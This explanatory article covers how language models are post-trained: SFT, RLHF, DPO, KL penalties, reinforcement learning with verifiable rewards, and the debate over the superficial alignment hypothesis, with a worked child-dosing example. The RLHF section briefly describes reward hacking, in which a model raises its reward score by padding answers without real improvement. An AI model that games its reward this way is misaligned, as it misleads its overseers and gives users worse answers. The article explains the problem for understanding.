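# Post-training language models for domain competence and user preference alignment

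## What pretraining and post-training do to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two broad phases. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which they run a huge body of text through the network and adjust it until it predicts that text well, producing a base model. Post-training then shapes what the model does for its users, such as following a request or solving an algebra problem. The term "post-training" came out of OpenAI, and Lambert (2026) traces its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023 in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

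Developers use post-training to make a model competent in a field such as medicine, law or mathematics, and to make it answer the way its users prefer. These two aims require different data, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other.

### Predicting the next token

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, before a model processes it. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, producing an answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining usually uses 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens of text, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

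For a text of $T$ tokens, pretraining minimises the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss, then adjusts it. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer.

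Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it faced two equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and notes that it does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

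The pretraining loss does not reward answering a question. Lambert illustrates this by giving two models an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

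Older base models strayed further from the user's request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its variables was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of a web page. The researchers had picked the prompts to illustrate the problem, and they noted that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time, so it had the ability but users could not rely on it. Base models have since become more flexible. Lambert attributes this to better mixtures of training data and to an intermediate stage called mid-training.

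### The stages after pretraining

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text. It needs a large collection of documents from the chosen domain, such as medical journals or court judgments, and every token in them provides a training signal. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count it as post-training, while Lambert's list of post-training methods leaves it out.

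Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training. It also uses next-token training, but on text that is narrower, of higher quality or closer to the model's intended tasks. This text might include textbooks, worked problems or very long documents. Mid-training can also adapt a model to a new method of computation instead of teaching it a subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes about 944 billion tokens of further training that adapted an existing model to a way of handling long texts that needs less computation.

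Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in those answers, so the model learns by imitation. For InstructGPT, the post-trained version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired labelers.

Preference optimisation uses data in which a person or another model has compared two or more answers to the same prompt and judged which is better. The judge does not have to write an ideal answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

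Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its own attempts, and a verifier checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The signal is sparse, since a solution thousands of tokens long may receive only one score. Where no exact check exists, developers can have a judge model score the answer against a list of criteria.

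Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs or token probabilities. The teacher is often a stronger model, but it can also be a specialist version of the same model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used them to generate training data for the final model. The final model performed slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

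These methods also differ in who wrote the text the model trains on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the whole field this way in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Text from other sources can show a model behaviour that it would not reliably produce by itself, while the model's own attempts expose the mistakes it actually makes. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one early mistake can lead a long solution into a situation that no example answer covers. Training on example answers alone gives the model little practice at recovering.

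### How far a model has moved

Every stage changes the weights, and developers need a measure of how much the behaviour has changed with them. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model it started from, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

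To compute the KL divergence, we draw answers from the trained model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. If the trained model gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. If training leaves the probabilities unchanged, the divergence is zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, though people often speak of it as one.

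RLHF uses the KL divergence to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer. The best penalty strength depends on the domain. DeepSeek-AI found that a weak penalty, or none at all, could work better for mathematics. A low divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because it is an average over many prompts and will hardly change if the model starts giving the wrong dose of one rare drug.

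### Competence, preference and a question about a dose

Domain competence means giving correct and complete answers to real questions in a field, as checked against facts or judged by experts. User preference alignment means giving answers in the form and tone that users or raters prefer. The two overlap because people generally prefer correct answers when they can recognise them.

The labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model was more useful, but this doesn't show that it had more medical knowledge. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's marks for conversation but hardly changed its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The instructions given to raters also affect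 a model's answers. The largest InstructGPT model, asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, replied that there were too many factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such hedging by telling labelers to reward humility.

Suppose a nurse asks a model how much of a syrup to give a child who weighs 12 kg. The hospital's guideline sets the dose at 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg per 5 ml, so the correct answer is 180 mg, or 7.5 ml. A model can fail to help the nurse in four ways.

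- It may lack the fact. Perhaps the guideline is new, or never appeared in the training text, and the model fills the gap with a plausible figure.
- It may have the fact but rarely produce it. Out of twenty attempts, one uses 15 mg per kilogram and the rest use an older figure that is more common on the web.
- It may start from the right dose and fail at the calculation, ending with 75 ml.
- It may reach 7.5 ml and bury it in the sixth paragraph of an essay on pharmacology, where a nurse in the middle of a shift will not find it.

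The first three are failures of domain competence, and the last is a failure of user preference alignment. They can be hard to tell apart from the output, since a wrong number looks the same whether the model never had the guideline or had it and made a mistake. Training that fixes one failure may do nothing for another. For example, rewarding a clear layout would make the answer easier for the nurse to read but would not correct a wrong dose.

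The distinction between the first two failures recurs throughout the field. Elicitation makes a model reliably do what it could already do some of the time, while extension gives it an ability or fact that it could not previously produce within a realistic number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "policy reshaping" and "effective support expansion". The definition of extension limits the number of attempts because a model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. A model that gives the right dose in one attempt out of twenty has a 92% chance of giving it at least once in fifty attempts, but a model that gives it once in a million attempts will almost certainly not produce it in fifty.

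Reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining, because a verifier can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. In an appendix, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits the mathematics and code in the pretraining text with enabling the base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, so that reinforcement learning could find and strengthen the good ones. A higher test score does not by itself show whether training added knowledge or elicited what the model already knew. Harmon and colleagues, who count the questions that a model answers incorrectly before a training stage and correctly afterward, caution that such changes often come from better elicitation rather than new knowledge. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that post-training does little except elicit what the model already has.

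### The changing scale of post-training

Post-training OpenAI's InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day.) Together, the two stages used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, though this figure leaves out the labelers' work. The share was still tiny in December 2024, when the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) listed 5,000 GPU hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or 0.2%.

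A year later, DeepSeek-AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost, and argued that open models had been lagging on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. By March 2026, the coding company Cursor had gone further. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computing than pretraining had. Cursor gives no absolute figures.

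Only outside estimates are available for the largest laboratories. Lambert's November talk reproduces one by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which covers Anthropic and OpenAI combined. It shows pretraining falling from 67% of their computing in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and because total computing is growing fast, pretraining's share could fall without the amount of pretraining falling. Post-training datasets have also grown. Harmon and colleagues write that they now often rival those of early pretraining in size, but they cite an earlier paper for this and did not measure it themselves.

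Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating the model's attempts at tasks. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to build Cantonese reasoning models, generating text took more than 80% of the time in a typical training step at both model sizes. Agent tasks take even longer. Lambert cites Microsoft AI figures showing that a typical attempt at a software engineering problem lasts 93 minutes.

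Smaller projects show no common pattern in how they divide GPU hours among training stages. The developers of the Cantonese models, who started from existing pretrained ones, spent 1,697 GPU hours on RLVR and 327 on all their other stages combined. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, lists about 35,000 GPU hours for continued pretraining, 17,205 for SFT and only 763 for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose developers did their own pretraining, which took 235,000 of roughly 250,000 GPU hours, while post-training took 4,000. GPU hours can overstate post-training's share of the computation, because the chips spend much of that stage waiting. EngGPT2's post-training accounts for 1.6% of the hours but only about 0.6% of the arithmetic.

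This spending can improve abilities that pretraining loss does not measure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's data show nearly identical pretraining losses for three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the company's internal capabilities index, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The index scores come from different test set-ups, so small gaps deserve little weight, but o3's twelve-point lead is the opposite of what the pretraining results would suggest.

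## How far pretraining fixes what a model can do

In *LIMA*, an experiment with 1,000 training examples, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can already write a good answer, along with many other kinds of text, and post-training teaches it to choose that kind. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training.

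The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were uniform in style.

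Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did better than a model trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the answers. But adding 30 dialogues to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%.

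These models are long out of date, and the percentages include ties. The comparison also measured which answers people preferred, so it is better evidence about user preference alignment than about domain competence.

### Few parameters, or only a prompt

Other researchers have supported the hypothesis by training very few parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed the directions in which a model's weights could move and trained only the numbers that set how far they moved. Because many layers share the same numbers, 13 of them, or 26 bytes, can adjust the whole network. Reinforcement learning with these 13 numbers raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

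Some of that gain may depend on how the researchers ran the test, since the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model under a different set-up. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. But Alibaba had already post-trained this model, so the experiment does not show how small a change would be enough for a base model.

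A prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing any weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, began by measuring how often a base model's predictions differ from those of its post-trained version. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were stylistic, such as "However" or the start of an apology, and they were concentrated near the beginning of the answer.

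Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens containing general instructions and three questions with carefully styled answers. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The largest Llama 2 base model also scored higher than its chat version (4.74 against 4.67), but the smallest scored lower (4.33 against 4.47).

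A follow-up, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), tried URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, all but two base models fell short of their official fine-tuned versions, and Lin and colleagues had already tested those two. The base models did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt has no examples of longer conversations. Lin and colleagues had cautioned that mathematics, coding and agent tasks might still need training.

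### Where small changes fall short

Tests with checkable answers are less favourable to the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of examples, up to 10,000. They tested mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law:

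$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. Each additional example raises accuracy by less than the one before, and the law must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The researchers separated style from reasoning by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the mistakes in every wrong answer. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. They also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the mathematics version 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, however, it rated the LIMA version's answer better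 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. A preference test like the one in *LIMA* can therefore favour the less competent model.

Even so, Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may only have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment. In a language model, many layers process the text so far, and a final matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze the layers of a Llama 2 base model and trained only a change to the final matrix, to make the model's output match the chat version's as closely as possible. This could alter which tokens the model chose but not how its layers processed the preceding text.

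Changing the final matrix was enough to match the chat version on tests of harmful and toxic prompts, and the altered model's rate of unsafe answers fell to zero. On GSM8K, however, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, while the chat version scored 23.0%. Across two model sizes, the change recovered 58% of the chat version's gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The TruthfulQA shortfall came mostly from the larger model, which reached 55% against the chat version's 71%, while the smaller one reached 66% against 68%.

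One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The altered model laid out its steps clearly and got all three subtotals right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. The two totals differ by only one digit, so the share of tokens that post-training changes is a poor measure of how much it matters.

### The shortest program that does the task

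Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis, which does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score:

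$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

Suppose the task is GSM8K and the target is 90%. A program written from scratch would have to handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program use a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, without counting the weights towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

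With a pretrained model, a program that performs a task might need only a good prompt and a few lines of code. The difference between its length and the length of the program needed without the model is the information the model contains about the task. Defined this way, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks which are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program with one.

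No algorithm can calculate these minimum lengths exactly, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound. The researchers built programs that stored a compressed prompt, a set of compressed training examples, or a small set of extra weights. They did not count the code of standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and extra weights among the longest. The three kinds of support for the hypothesis thus became three ways of finding a short program.

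Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 545-byte program raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. Even the largest programs did not substantially improve on that. The researchers could not estimate how long the shortest program would be without a pretrained model, so they measured only the length with one.

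Reaching a model's best score can take far more information. Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, levelled off on GSM8K only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. That upper bound is probably loose, because the GSM8K training data took up less than 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle be much shorter.

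Post-training reduced these lengths by orders of magnitude. With the post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, hardly improved the scores. The models' developers had included the training data for both tests in post-training, which may explain some of the reduction.

Including a target score in the definition helps reconcile the earlier results. A short program can bring a large gain even if the last few points need much more data, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' method, which changes only the final matrix, and found that it gave longer programs and lower scores than the alternatives. They saw no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a change to that matrix can reach.

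### Why a small change can be hard to find

A short program can take a lot of work to find. A ten-digit telephone number contains only about 33 bits of information, but someone who did not know it would have ten billion possibilities to try. Morris and colleagues trained their 26 bytes with three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. This took about 90,000 attempts, not counting the runs they used to choose the training settings. A developer may therefore need a large dataset and a lot of computing to find a change that is only tens of bytes long.

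Some useful changes to a pretrained model's weights are easy to find, though. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added random noise to the weights thousands of times, tested every altered copy and let the best 50 vote on each answer. This often worked as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, although the models trained by standard methods usually answered without voting. With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, the method reached 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from corrected formatting and 12.3 from problems that the original model had got wrong.

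Trying small random changes to a model failed on models without pretraining and on a very small pretrained one, and began to bring large gains only at around 1.5 billion parameters. After extensive pretraining, many small changes to a large model seem to improve it on particular tasks. The gains levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and the researchers leave open whether the method could produce a dramatically new skill.

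### Post-training without pretraining

If post-training could only bring out what pretraining had put in, it would not help a model with random weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found almost no benefit on GSM8K, where a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1%, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz got a very different result by using much more data in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026).

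They trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on millions of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming, using about 100 billion tokens for each model. Some models started from random weights, some from a brief pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, and some from Alibaba's full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

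| Test and model size | No pretraining | 10 billion tokens | Full pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 7 billion parameters | 79.5 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| Average of four mathematics competitions, 7 billion | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.9 |
| LiveCodeBench V5 (programming), 14 billion | 51.0 | 53.9 | 60.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model without pretraining scored 43% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students. Most models without pretraining scored roughly 8 to 20 percentage points below the fully pretrained ones. The brief pretraining closed 25% to 84% of the gap in most cases but did not help the smallest models. The researchers had not deliberately included any mathematics or programming text in it, so they suggest that it helped by teaching the models basic language and giving the weights a better starting point.

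This is strong evidence that post-training can build a skill. But 100 billion tokens is more than 130,000 times the size of LIMA's training set, and SFT on that scale resembles pretraining on a narrow subject. The result also depended indirectly on pretraining, because other pretrained models had written the solutions. The skills were also narrow, since models trained on mathematics did poorly at programming and vice versa, even when they had been fully pretrained.

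Hassid and colleagues note that competition problems require little world knowledge, so they favour models without pretraining. A randomly initialised model could not, for example, learn medicine from worked algebra problems.

### Elicitation and accessible support

Lambert accepts part of the intuition behind *LIMA* but thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour in the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then make the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions, while most of the pretraining stayed the same.

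Lambert objects to the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raise its scores on other reasoning tests. He sees this as a change that goes well beyond style. He also notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked examples, which he takes as a sign that the ability was already latent.

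That inference is plausible, but a better training signal could also explain the difference. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills. He says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to it in pretraining. Elicitation is therefore a useful working assumption, but it is hard to disprove. He also counts mid-training as part of post-training, although mid-training can add a lot of new text.

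In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Elicitation works within this set, while extension, which they call capability creation, enlarges it.

Their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, as in RLHF. Mathematically, the best possible result of that training is:

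$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z$ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose the nurse's model gives the right dose in one attempt out of twenty, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training then raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, from 1:19 to 55:19, so the model gets the dose right 74% of the time. If its initial chance of being right were one in a million, the same training would raise it only to about one in 18,000. A smaller $\beta$ would increase the factor, but the model would still almost never produce a correct answer to reward during training.

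Li and Liu distinguish rare answers from answers behind a barrier. A rare answer turns up if the model makes enough attempts, which is why researchers measure success over many attempts (pass@k). An answer behind a barrier needs a series of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling almost never completes. Getting past the barrier takes something more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, a reward for intermediate steps, or a tool that supplies new information.

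The same training method can therefore either elicit what a model can already do or extend it. SFT on answers that the model could already write elicits existing abilities, while the SFT that Hassid and colleagues applied to random weights added new ones. Whether reinforcement learning extends reasoning likewise depends on where the successful attempts come from.

Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single agreed way to measure accessible support, which depends on the model, the sampling method and the budget. The same improvement could count as elicitation for a laboratory that can run 10,000 attempts per problem and as extension for one that can run only ten.

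### Three meanings of "fixed by pretraining"

The claim that pretraining fixes what a model can do might mean that post-training cannot add new facts, cannot add new skills, or cannot change the model without a lot of data or compute.

There is little evidence on new facts, but it suggests that pretraining does not strictly limit whether a model can learn them later. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. The models could learn the events, and one first trained on multi-hop questions was better at using them than the base model was. This was a small test on one model. Most of the other experiments used mathematics, coding or style, so they show little about facts.

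Post-training can add new skills, since models with random weights learned to solve competition problems from SFT alone. They needed an enormous number of worked solutions, however. When a few hundred examples or a short prompt produces a large gain, it is more likely eliciting a skill the model already had, because so little information could hardly contain the whole skill.

The claim with the least support is that changing a pretrained model must take a lot of data or a large update. A thousand examples or a page of prompt can change its style, and an update of a few hundred bytes can raise its mathematics scores substantially. Pretraining makes such small changes sufficient. Reaching the best score a model is capable of can still take much more data, and even a small update may take a long search to find.

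## Training a model to answer as users prefer

A thousand good examples can change a model's style, but someone has to write them, and for many requests nobody can specify what a good answer is. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a humorous reply. No formula measures how funny a reply is, so developers cannot train on humour directly. But most people can read two replies and pick the funnier one, and preference optimisation turns such choices into a training signal.

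### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF begins with a reward model that learns to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number, or reward, for each answer. The standard way to turn two rewards into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

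Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $r$ is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

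The predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so the winner of a comparison may be an excellent answer or just the better of two poor ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this step assumes that a single number can represent what a user wants and that a neural network can learn to compute it. Raters see only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write, so the reward model often has to score text unlike anything in its training data and may score it wrongly.

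Developers then train the language model to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The usual algorithm for this has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. The task is hard because the model chooses each token from a large vocabulary (32,000 tokens for LLaMA) and may be scored only on the finished answer.

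The KL penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. If the penalty is too weak, training can lead to reward hacking, where the language model's score rises without an improvement in what the score was meant to measure. For example, if raters tended to choose longer answers, the language model might learn to pad its answers.

### Direct preference optimisation, with numbers

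In 2023 researchers found a way to skip the reward model. They took the formula for the best possible result of training with a KL penalty, shown in the previous section, and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. Putting it into the formula gives the DPO loss for one pair of answers:

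$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose two answers to the nurse's question both give the right dose, 7.5 ml. The short answer gives it in the first line and the long one in the sixth paragraph, and the rater prefers the short one. The starting model assigns the short answer a log-probability of −40 and the long one −300. Long answers usually have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Before training, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69.

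After some training, the log-probability of the short answer has risen to −38 and that of the long one has fallen to −308. The log-ratios are +2 and −8, so the margin, the number inside $\sigma$, is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. The loss is now 0.31. The model has become about 7 times as likely to write that exact short answer and about 3,000 times less likely to write the long one.

The loss can be the same even if both answers become less likely. If the short answer fell to −45 and the long one to −315, the log-ratios would be −5 and −15, and the margin would again be 1. The short answer would be about 150 times less likely than at the start, and the lost probability would go to answers that no rater had compared. Some developers add an SFT term to the loss to keep the preferred answer likely. The DPO loss also never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart, though more and more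 weakly.

### What a comparison can teach

Suppose the model does not know the guideline, and its two answers are 75 ml and 90 ml. Both are dangerous, but the rater has to choose, and picks 75 ml. That choice carries at most one bit of information, and training on it makes 75 ml more likely relative to 90 ml. Neither answer contains the figure 7.5, so nothing in the pair favours it over any other dose.

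A long series of comparisons could in principle narrow down the dose, as in a guessing game where the only replies are "higher" and "lower", but a sentence stating the dose would be far quicker.

If one of the answers does contain the right dose, preference training can make the model give it more often. Often the model itself wrote that answer, so training elicits something it could already produce. If a stronger chatbot wrote it, the model learns partly by imitating that chatbot. In both cases the rater has to recognise the right dose. Raters who cannot may choose by layout or tone instead, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

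One hundred thousand comparisons of a model's own answers supply at most 12.5 kilobytes of information about which answers are better. That is too little to hold much of a pharmacology reference, but it may be enough to improve skills the model already has, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 545-byte program did.

### Exam scores and confidence

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of exams before and after RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. This small difference fits the idea that comparisons add few facts. But scores on individual exams went up or down, so the average could hide gains in some subjects and losses in others.

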